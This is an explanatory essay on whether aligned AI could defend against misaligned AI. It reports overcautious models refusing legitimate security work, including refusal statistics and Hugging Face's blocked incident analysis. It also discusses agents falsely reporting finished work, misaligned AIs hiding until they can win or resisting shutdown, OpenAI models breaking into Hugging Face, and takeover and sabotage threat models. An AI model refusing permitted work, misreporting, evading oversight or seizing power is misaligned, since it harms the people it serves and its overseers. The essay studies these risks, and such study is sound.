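Buterin assumes that a second AI, nearly as capable as the leader, will be working for people. The researcher Abram Demski replied that in *AI 2027* the best AIs have all joined one coalition. People would therefore be relying on their attackers to build the defenses, he argued, and the attackers could leave out any that would stop them. He doubted that more competition would solve this, because even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Kokotajlo imagined that by 2028 the leading companies would have bought, partnered with or crushed their rivals.

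Davidson put more trust in the people inside the leading company, who don't want to die and could order their AIs to work on defense. He also saw Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge the laboratories into a single project, since just one laboratory with an aligned AI might be enough to protect everyone.

Someone would still have to pay for these defenses. *Preparing for Launch*, from the innovation policy think tank IFP, warns that no law of economics makes defensive capabilities keep pace with offensive ones, and that AI companies have weak incentives to close the gap. Buterin made a similar complaint in 2024, saying that nearly everyone agreed after COVID-19 that indoor air filtering was a good idea, but hardly anyone was installing it.

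Some of these defenses don't need a trustworthy AI. Ordinary manufacturers can make filters and ultraviolet lamps now, before any AI can interfere. The personal adviser is much harder to build, because it has to be loyal and nearly as capable as the AI it guards against. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on the advisers. He wrote that nobody would be able to build them until 2028, and that by then OpenBrain's AI might already be working against anyone who tried.

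## The argument that aligned defenders are handicapped

Even a loyal and capable defender may lose if it has to follow rules that its opponent can ignore. An aligned AI has four main handicaps. It takes time and money to align, it has to obey the law, it often has to wait for a person to approve what it does, and it refuses to do some things that would help it win. People could remove some of these handicaps, but not all, by changing their rules.

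### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the time, compute or capability that a developer gives up to make an AI aligned. Suppose two companies each have 100 chips and finish training equally good models on the same day. One releases its model at once and runs it on every chip. The other spends three months testing and retraining its model, then sets aside 20 chips for a second model that checks the first one's work. It would also give up capability if it avoided a training method that produces stronger models whose reasoning nobody can follow.

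A large aligned side can spare the compute that the tax requires. If it has 99% of the world's chips and uses a fifth of them for checking, it still has 79% for everything else, against the attacker's 1%. Delay is a harder problem, because more chips won't necessarily let a company finish a year of alignment research in a month. Kokotajlo's estimate that alignment would probably take more than a year is therefore more worrying for defenders than the compute needed for monitoring. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* lists the tax among the factors that decide whether a defensive AI could keep a strong lead over unaligned ones.

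The handicap may be smaller than it looks. Customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions, so companies would do some alignment work even if takeover were impossible. A misaligned AI in hiding is also constrained, because it has to do its assigned work well enough to avoid suspicion and can use only the compute that nobody is checking.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that at present nobody can align a superintelligence, however much they spend. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond to people who want the "good guys" to build superintelligence first. They argue that modern methods don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend, so it makes no difference who the operators are. They compare AI engineers unfavorably with the staff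 of Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, though they neglected the manual.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* argues that setting AIs against one another wouldn't help, using an analogy in which a few children govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which suits the children, and the children pay informers from a treasure chest. This lasts only until the sociopaths can take the chest. AIs might also find it easier to bargain with each other than with people. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* suggests that two AIs could inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. If an AI made humans a similar offer, they couldn't tell whether it was a trick.

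If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, there will be no friendly side to be handicapped. But their story assumes the point in dispute by starting with a city where every resident is a sociopath. In a mixed population, some AIs would report a plot because they wanted to, which would make plotting riskier. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that no AI smart enough to matter will want to report one. Evidence from current models doesn't settle the question. In Anthropic's recreated hacking exercise, its newer models behaved better than an older one, so behavior can improve, but they were still willing to do severe harm far too often for a defender.

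### Why a weaker defender may not be enough

Chris van Merwijk's *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that an AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AIs it defends against if it is to protect people indefinitely without damaging humanity's prospects itself. It might need those capabilities at a higher or lower level than the attacker, and might also need others, such as skill in tracking suspects. With the attacker's resources, it could do the same damage. If the thesis is right, developers can't avoid much of the tax by using a weak AI as a guard, even though people find a weak AI easier to check than a strong one.

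He gave several reasons. Attackers and defenders need the same understanding of the world, which is why a reformed hacker can work in computer security. Both have to search for weaknesses, because a defender can't wait to learn from the first successful attack if it would be catastrophic. Lopsided conflicts also contain evenly matched fights. An army and a guerrilla force have very different tasks, but when they meet, both need soldiers who shoot well.

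Van Merwijk also described how the thesis could fail. An attacker needs only one weakness, so a defender has to rule them all out, but the defender can sometimes do that without understanding each possible attack. For example, programmers can prove mathematically that software is free of a whole category of flaws, which takes different skills from hacking. Buterin's air filters are another example, since they catch germs that their makers have never heard of, and people can install them without knowing how to design a virus. Van Merwijk called his post a quick sketch and suspected that he had stated the thesis too strongly. The thesis seems most convincing for defenders who have to find and stop an active opponent, and least convincing for hardening.

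### Refusal of legitimate security work

If attack and defense need the same knowledge, requests for help with them will look alike. Developers train models to refuse requests that resemble hacking, and add filters to block them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders, using 2,390 legitimate requests from a college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three AI models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers that left out the useful details as refusals. The models refused most often when asked to harden systems (43.8%) or analyze malware (34.3%), and never refused to analyze logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

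The models refused more often when users said they had authorization. They refused 21.8% of requests that included a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team", compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers deleted those phrases and tried the same tasks again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, because attackers often make them too.

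The three models date from 2024, so these exact rates probably don't apply to current ones. The study was also limited to single exchanges with people, who can rephrase a request. Campbell and colleagues worry more about autonomous agents. They didn't test this, but an agent that meets a refusal might skip the step, leave the system exposed and report that it has finished.

In July 2026, refusals hindered the response to a real attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company's monitoring caught them. Its security team asked leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, to help analyze the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required large volumes of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish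 an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and used it to analyze more than 17,000 logs (Fortune, 2026). The SANS Institute noted that the attacking models had been running with reduced refusals for OpenAI's test.

The episode directly demonstrates the handicap, although the defenders still removed the attacker and fixed the weakness. It is less clear that alignment caused the handicap. An AI that was trying to do what Hugging Face intended would have analyzed the logs. Developers built the safeguards because they don't want to help strangers break into computers, and they had no reliable way to tell who was asking.

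### What trusted access changes

AI companies now try to solve this by checking who the user is. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program would grow to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how a model's permissions affect what defenders can do with it. A user asks for code that exploits a published flaw, to check that a repair works. GPT-5.5 refuses by default and may offer safer help, such as a tool that looks for the vulnerable version, but it writes the exploit for a verified defender. If the user then wants to run the exploit against a live target, GPT-5.5 refuses even a verified defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is available to a smaller group of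 partners, agrees. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be significantly more capable, so the handicap in these examples came from what the models were permitted to do. However, OpenAI chose the examples, and they don't show how often the models still refuse verified defenders.

Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers. The lowest covers incident response and malware analysis, the help Hugging Face needed, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for it in two days. The middle tier covers authorized attacks on an organization's own systems. Its target is two weeks, but reviews have taken longer because of high demand. A defender who applies after an attack has begun will probably be too late. For a similar reason, Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

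Reducing safeguards is also dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models all happened during tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models in this way to commit to a set of precautions.

### Waiting for approval

People often require an AI agent to get permission before it does anything important. This protects them from the agent's mistakes, but an attacker doesn't have to ask. Suppose an attacking agent takes over another computer every five minutes. The defending agent could cut off the attacker in seconds, but it first needs approval from an engineer, who takes half an hour to answer. The attacker gains six computers in that time. If the engineer is asleep and answers after eight hours, the attacker gains 96.

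Attacks are already fast enough for delays in human decisions to matter. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the models did in hours what would have taken a skilled human weeks. AI also speeds up the response. Forkast reported that Hugging Face's AI agents reconstructed the sequence of events in hours rather than days. But faster analysis is of limited use if defenders must still wait for a person before taking the next step.

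For routine defense, people can give permission in advance. Banks let software block a suspicious card payment without asking anyone, because a mistaken block is easy to undo. Similarly, a company could let its agent disconnect a laptop or cancel a stolen password at any hour. Reclaim Security, which fixes weaknesses in its customers' systems, uses AI for research but never lets the model run the fix. It says every fix follows a set procedure and is reversible. People can review such a procedure long before an attack.

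Advance permission works less well for large or unfamiliar actions. A hospital might let its agent disconnect one office computer but not the whole intensive care unit. If it allowed both, an attacker could disrupt care by faking an infection in the unit and tricking the agent into disconnecting it. People will probably want to approve actions themselves when a mistake would do the most harm, so the delay is likely to remain for those actions.

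### What the law allows

Otto and SammyDMartin think that obeying the law could be a major disadvantage. A misaligned AI can spread to every server it can hack and use money from hacked accounts to hire people. An aligned defender can't do these things because it acts for people or companies that must obey the law and are liable if they don't, though it may have lawful resources that the misaligned AI lacks. They doubt that letting the defender commit small offenses would work, because the more powerful an AI is, the more its lawbreaking would alarm the public. The backlash might be so great that the AI could continue only by taking over the world itself.

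The limits are especially strict when a defender wants to strike back. Suppose a hospital's agent traces an attack to a bakery's computer that the attacker has hacked. The agent may block the connection, warn the bakery and, if the bakery agrees, clean the computer. In the United States, it may not break in to delete the attacker's software, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorized access a crime and has no exception for victims who hit back. A 2019 bill would have let victims enter an attacker's computer for limited purposes, but Congress didn't pass it.

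The act does exempt lawfully authorized work by law enforcement. In 2021, the FBI got a court's permission to remove attackers' software from hundreds of American computers. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest that defending AIs might operate as part of the police, the army or the security services, because a government has more legal freedom to stop a hostile AI. They warn that looser laws for defensive AI could themselves endanger people and might be hard to pass. Permission would also depend on the jurisdiction, and an attacker could move between countries in seconds.

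A harder case is an AI that takes over without breaking the law. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that nobody would have legal grounds to stop such an AI once it was in use. An AI that built up power slowly might do much of it legally, for example by winning contracts and building factories.

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be designed to refuse illegal actions, even for the people they serve. Such an agent would not help an official break the law, whether the official wanted to stop an attack or was describing a coup as self-defense. Legislators could still give it more freedom by changing the law.

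### Refusing drastic actions

Some effective defenses would harm the people they are supposed to protect, or expose them to risks they haven't accepted. Otto and SammyDMartin mention vaccines that spread from person to person. These might catch up with an engineered plague, but they would also reach people who had never agreed to take them. An attacker can release a plague without anyone's consent, but the law or the public might not allow defenders to release such a vaccine.

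Existing rules exclude some drastic measures. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it stops working) and physical damage in every tier of its program. Even its most trusted customers therefore can't use Claude to flood an attacker's servers or wipe them all. Anthropic might change that policy in a war for control of the world.

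Restraint can also help a defender. An AI that investigates a break-in may need to read an organization's private records and passwords, and few organizations would give that access to an agent that might retaliate without permission. A defender known to follow its instructions could work inside far more networks than one known to be ruthless.

### What permission cannot remove

If legislators and owners gave a defending AI every permission it was likely to need, most refusals of ordinary security work would disappear, along with the wait for routine approvals and some of the legal limits. Aligning the AI would still take resources. The AI would also still refuse to sacrifice a large number of bystanders, because hardly anyone wants a defender to do that, and an AI that did would not be doing what people intend. People would probably also insist on being able to correct the defender or switch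 it off, which is a sensible precaution but becomes a handicap if they stop the defender by mistake or an attacker tricks them into it.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argued that powerful good AIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because people wouldn't trust them. He thought better cybersecurity and global coordination were unlikely to solve the problem, and that the only feasible answers might be extreme. One is to prevent everyone, by force if necessary, from building AI this powerful. Another is to rely on friendly AIs that people can't correct or switch off. Such an AI would escape many of the handicaps, but nobody could fix any mistake its developers had made about its goals.

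## The argument for stopping misaligned AI before it attacks

Preventing everyone from building very powerful AI, the first of Byrnes's extreme answers, makes sense only if waiting for an attack is too dangerous. The strongest case for that view is that people usually make technology safe by learning from its failures, as when investigators find the cause of an airliner crash and engineers fix the rest of the fleet, and this method fails for an AI capable of killing everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that developers can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, but have to get the first AI that dangerous right on the "first critical try", because nobody would survive to correct it.

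The usual reason for waiting, that it brings better information, may not apply to a clever misaligned AI, because it will behave well until it can win. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a widely used AI is planning a takeover, and they decide to watch it for six months before acting. If it is planning one, they may know no more at the end than they did at the start, and they may get no real proof until it attacks.

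Yudkowsky also thought that time was limited. He expected that two years after one developer could build an AI able to destroy the world, about five others could too. He argued that it would not be enough for the leader to build a weak, harmless AI. A sponge is safe, he wrote, but it doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. Even if all the large developers chose not to build a dangerous AI, he thought smaller ones would eventually be able to as chips and algorithms improved.

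The argument depends on the premise that one successful attack is final, which Buterin and Davidson doubt. The break-ins of 2026 also did real damage but left people free to respond, which shows that some warnings come early, though the agents involved were reckless rather than patient.

### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single action that prevents anyone from later building or running dangerous AI. In Yudkowsky's usual example, "burn all GPUs", a powerful AI would build microscopic machines to find and destroy every GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs AI models. He said he didn't advocate this. He chose it because he thought it required slightly more power than a real pivotal act would, and because he thought every real candidate was too politically unacceptable to use as an example.

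Yudkowsky argued that no weak pivotal act exists. Stopping every other developer takes a lot of power, and an AI with that much power can't be safe merely because it is weak. People can't stop the others today without such an AI, because their rivals are about as strong as they are and don't want to be stopped. An AI that improved public debate would be welcome, but it wouldn't stop a company that was six months behind. The AI would therefore have to be capable of killing everyone and reliably not do it. He compared it to a nuclear core, which is safe only while people maintain the features that prevent a meltdown.

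This makes the plan very demanding, since he thinks nobody yet knows how to align such an AI. He used the idea partly to test other people's alignment proposals, asking whether they would work on a system strong enough to shut down all the world's GPUs.

### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agreed in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that AI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build safe AI left every other project running, one of them would probably build an unsafe AI eventually. But he denied that the first group should therefore shut the others down by force, by which he meant hacking rivals' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running automated media campaigns against them, or threatening them.

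Critch expected such a plan to do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company that intends to attack its neighbors will struggle to cooperate with them, and its own staff will distrust new colleagues who question the plan. Employees change jobs, so rivals will hear about the plan. They will race harder, because they expect the winner to take everything, and they may fear for their physical safety. If the company obtains a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. The AI that recommends or carries out the attack might also be deceiving them.

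Critch thought it would be better for developers to demonstrate other surprising capabilities, which they will probably have before they have an AI that powerful, to influential outsiders who can then help regulate the technology. He wanted humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he didn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to build them. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that the world could change course through many acts by many people and institutions. This would be harder to coordinate than one act but would involve less extreme risks.

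One reader of the first post replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reader thought that people who favor pivotal acts are mostly pessimistic about persuading bodies such as the United Nations to care. The disagreement is largely about politics. Critch's approach is clearly safer if outsiders will respond to evidence. Even if they won't, a secret plan for an attack would make the race more dangerous, as Critch argues.

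### False alarms

Early action means acting on suspicion, and some suspects will be innocent. Suppose investigators test 1,000 AIs, of which 10 are dangerous, and the test is right 95% of the time for dangerous and harmless AIs alike. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

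The test flags about 59 AIs, but only 9 or 10 of them, about 16%, are dangerous. Harmless AIs are so much more common that the 5% wrongly flagged outnumber the 95% of dangerous AIs that the test catches. If only one of the 1,000 AIs were dangerous, about 2% of the flagged AIs would be dangerous.

The investigators' next step should depend on whether they can undo it. If they suspend all 59 AIs for a week, the owners of about 50 harmless ones lose a week's work and then get their AIs back. Meanwhile, the investigators can run a second test. If its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 11 or 12 of the 59, and about 9 of those would be dangerous. In practice, two tests based on similar warning signs would make many of the same mistakes, so the second would help less.

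Deleting all 59 would destroy about five harmless AIs for every dangerous one, and some of the harmless ones might be defenders. Bombing the data centers that run them could kill people and start a war by mistake. Either step could still be worthwhile if stopping a dangerous AI prevented more than about five times the harm caused by each mistake. Someone who expects a dangerous AI to kill everyone might accept those mistakes. But suspending the AIs is the better choice if it would prevent the same harm.

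Suspension doesn't work against an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere. If the test's errors are independent, it also has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of the 10 dangerous AIs, and one may be enough to carry out an attack. Investigators could catch more by flagging AIs on weaker evidence, but they would also flag more harmless ones. Those extra mistakes are tolerable if flagged AIs are suspended for a week, but much less so if they are hit with missiles.

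### Licensing and shutdown under law

The least forceful kind of early action takes place before a dangerous AI exists. In an essay on what he calls capability restraint, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, argued for "building the brakes", or creating a way to slow AI development if needed. It would be illegal for a developer to take its next step without first convincing an independent regulator that the step was safe. Carlsmith compared this to the rules for nuclear power and commercial flight. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator likewise wouldn't need to control powerful AIs of its own.

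AI companies were proposing rules of this kind by late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November he proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

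Limiting how fast AI capabilities advance requires a way to measure them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their AIs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under the limit and still make its model much more capable.

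Delay would postpone the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith roughly estimated how much delay would be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumed a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thought each of the first few years of extra research would easily achieve that, but perhaps not every year for decades.

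### Limits between countries

A national law doesn't bind foreign developers, so a country may fear that restraint will let its rival build superintelligence first. Carlsmith argued that this situation isn't necessarily as bad as an ordinary arms race. In his example, a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

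To work out what the country would do, suppose that it values a world it leads at 100, a shared world at 75, a world its rival leads at 50, and extinction at 0. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The average value to the country is then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Country races | 50 | 35 |

Each country does best by doing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. If each country trusts the other to hold back, neither wants to race.

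The result changes if the country values a world led by its rival at 0 and a shared world at only 50. Mutual restraint is then worth 45, while racing against a restrained rival is still worth 50, so the country races whatever the rival does. A deal can therefore fail even if both governments believe the risk of extinction is real. Carlsmith added that a government that doesn't believe in the risk may race anyway.

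Each side would also have to check that the other was keeping its word. Advanced chips are relatively easy to monitor, because only a few companies make them and large data centers are hard to hide. Algorithms are harder to monitor, and better ones let a cheat do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith used an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, or AI researchers might speed it up. He concluded that limits on compute could probably hold for at least a few years but might not for decades.

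Restarting development safely would create another problem. An international regulator would have to study a company's methods before approving its next model, and the regulator's staff might pass those methods to a rival government. Carlsmith had no complete answer to this.

People who agree that AI development should slow down still disagree about whether that requires a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

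In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. The talks give some support to Critch's hope that outsiders would get involved, but they haven't yet limited what anyone can build.

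### The security dilemma

Talks like these are difficult partly because of the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second country arms in response, and both end up in more danger even if neither wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

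AI fits the second condition well. If a country builds an enormous data center to run defending AIs, its rivals see the same building, chips and power lines they would see if it were preparing an attack. Buterin's air filters don't have this problem. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) reported that analysts warned the race between the two countries could drive humanity "off a cliff".

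### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this fear could be a source of stability. According to the paper, countries have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because everyone is in danger if the rival loses control of its AI, and the rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control. The paper argues that countries will therefore threaten to sabotage such projects, and that the threat may deter anyone from starting one. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

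Sabotage could begin with spying, then move to tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs badly. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, missile strikes on the site, and finally wider hostilities. Burying a data center would offer limited protection, since insiders could still damage it. Construction would also take three to five times as long, and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

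*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that countries keep crises under control by making their escalation steps clear in advance, building data centers far from cities, allowing inspections and setting up joint off-switches. It rejects voluntary moratoriums. It argues that armed forces want the same capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force wouldn't hold.

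False alarms are a serious problem for MAIM. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's proponents underestimated how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace, so a country might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also skeptical. Carlsmith thought MAIM looked dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on countries being unable to defend their projects from sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics, argues that building superintelligence would give countries reasons for conflict with or without MAIM.

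That reply is plausible, but it doesn't make the threats accurate. MAIM also deters governments rather than AIs. It might stop a project before it produced a misaligned AI, but a strike on one data center would do little against an AI that had already spread to others. A nervous rival might also sabotage a careful project as readily as a reckless one, which could deprive the world of an aligned defender.

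### Making attackers expect to be caught

Computer security specialists also describe an attacker's dilemma. An attacker has to stay hidden through every stage of an operation, while a defender may need to notice only one. If an attack has 10 stages and each carries an independent 10% risk of discovery, the overall risk is about 65%. Larger plots usually have more stages and more people who might report them.

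An argument from 2026 extends this to a world of many powers, which don't need one dominant enforcer if each expects to lose by attacking. Suppose a government would gain 100 from a successful secret attack and lose 400 through sanctions or retaliation if caught. On average, it would lose by attacking if the chance of being caught exceeded 20%. Better monitoring of chips and data centers would raise that chance, so it could make peace more stable without giving anyone a new weapon. A harsher penalty would also help.

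This works only on an attacker who makes such calculations and has something to lose. It would therefore do little to prevent a blitz, and the same is true of the deterrent Buterin hopes for. The penalty also disappears if the attack destroys everyone who could impose it, though monitoring could still help defenders interrupt the attack.

### Permanent dominance by one aligned AI

The most forceful alternative is to let one aligned AI become so powerful that no other AI could challenge it. It could watch every large data center and shut down dangerous projects, so people wouldn't have to rely on treaties or on rivals behaving sensibly.

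Other people might try to destroy an AI before it gained the power to remake the world, even if it were perfectly aligned with its makers. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* asks readers to imagine someone about to press a button that switches on such an AI. One at a time, all eight billion people learn what the button does and get the chance to shoot the person without punishment. The author guesses that someone would shoot before the hundredth person's turn. Religions, governments and cultures disagree about what a good world is, and some would see an AI with somebody else's values as a threat to their existence.

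One reader objected that a similar argument would have condemned industrialization. If Google built an AI that did only what Google wanted, the reader wrote, another company could sell one that did what its customers wanted. This objection is reasonable in a competitive market, but a permanently dominant AI could prevent anyone from offering an alternative.

Carlsmith's main worry about restraint was that it might concentrate power in this way, especially if one country used AI to gain military supremacy and then imposed limits on everyone else. Permanent dominance would also be the hardest of these measures to undo. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that attempting to achieve it could start a conflict. A government project to win such a monopoly would be visible by satellite and vulnerable to attack, and they didn't expect China to do nothing while the United States finished one.

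## The argument that law and institutions favor the human side

An aligned AI would have less need to dominate the world if existing institutions already supported it. Banks, courts, power companies and armies work for people today, and an AI that people trust could use them openly. The side already in place keeps the assets and relationships it has built up, an advantage called incumbency.

Suppose two AIs each need 10,000 chips for a month. The first works for a group of hospitals, which signs a contract with a data center and pays the bill. If the data center doesn't deliver, the hospitals can sue. The second AI has escaped from its developer. It has to steal the chips or rent them under a false name, and it can't sue if the seller cheats it. If an engineer at the data center notices something odd, the hospitals can explain what their AI is doing, while the escaped AI may lose everything.

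The lawful side can also warn the public, ask other companies for their records, and call the police or the army. Otto and SammyDMartin note that how much help a defending AI gets will probably depend on who operates it. A telephone company would presumably cut off an attacker faster for a national government than for a small start-up.

They also discuss having aligned AIs occupy important parts of the economy, leaving misaligned ones with less money and fewer footholds there. But they note that law-abiding AIs can't occupy illegal niches such as theft, which can be very profitable, and that a misaligned AI may not need a large economic presence to take over. Making a plague, for instance, would probably cost far less than building an army.

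### Possession and legitimacy

Someone can possess an asset without having legitimacy, which is other people's belief that they have the right to use it. An AI that steals a general's password can send orders to the troops, but officers who learn of the theft will stop obeying. A judge has no troops, but people usually follow a judge's rulings because they accept the judge's authority.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain that the law's support is so valuable because law gives millions of people the same expectations about what everyone else will do. By default, lawyers, judges, police and even soldiers enforce it, because anyone who deviates alone risks punishment and these people can't quickly agree on a different rule. Soldiers who receive a strange order, for example, will each wonder what the others will do, and they are likely to reach the same answer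 because they can all look to the law.

At present, the law treats an AI as its developer's property, which the developer may change or delete. Salib and Goldstein expect that the government would intervene on the developer's side if an AI violently resisted being shut down. They also see a danger in this support, because it gives the AI a reason to attack everyone who might help the developer. These potential helpers share the risk of replacing a faulty AI, though the developer gets most of the benefit.

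### Five forms for a defensive AI

Otto and SammyDMartin list five kinds of organization that a defensive AI could resemble or join. To see how they differ, suppose a misaligned AI has broken into a bank in Ohio and is also running copies of itself in a data center overseas.

- A private security AI could remove the attacker from the bank's computers, because the bank hired it. It would have few legal options anywhere else. The bank could cancel the contract, and a court could make the security company pay for any damage.
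- A police AI could pursue the attacker beyond the bank's own systems, but only after the attacker had broken a law, and only within the country. Judges would normally have to approve its searches.
- An army AI could strike the data center overseas, subject to the law of war. The other country might treat this as an act of war. It typically couldn't act against its own country's citizens, or presumably against AIs that serve them.
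- A security service AI could work in secret at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law. Discovery could start a conflict, and secrecy would leave few people able to check what it was doing.
- A sovereign AI would take over the functions of a state while closely advising its leader. It could presumably do anything the constitution allowed.

An owner who wants to stop an escaped AI can authorize a private defender to do it. If the owner approves of what the AI is doing, or doesn't believe it is dangerous, perhaps only the police could intervene.

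A more powerful defender could do more harm if it were misaligned. Otto and SammyDMartin think the first four kinds would have to be reliably aligned with a country's political leaders. A sovereign AI that didn't answer to those leaders might need a democratic mandate, and Otto and SammyDMartin are unsure whether the public would accept that. If people could never remove the AI, it would have taken over, even if they had voted for it.

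Loyalty to political leaders is also dangerous, since a president could order a police AI to arrest the opposition. An AI trained to follow the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would refuse such an order. This restraint is a handicap in a fight, but people may be unwilling to give an AI police powers without it.

### Trading with misaligned AIs

Institutions might also restrain AIs that nobody has managed to align. Salib and Goldstein are mainly interested in AIs of roughly human ability, which are strong enough to have some chance of escaping control but could still lose a war. They describe the choice facing each side with the following payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

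| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AIs alone | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 | 1,000 each |

"Attack" includes shutting down or retraining the AIs. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment adds little, because they already expect people to delete them.

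Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and a war would end all future deals. Suppose peace is worth 3,000 to each side and trade adds 300 a year. After seven years, the AIs have gained 5,100, more than a successful attack at the start would have given them.

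With enough trade, the situation becomes a stag hunt, like that of two countries deciding whether to race, so trust between the two sides matters. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant these rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that people intend to keep the peace.

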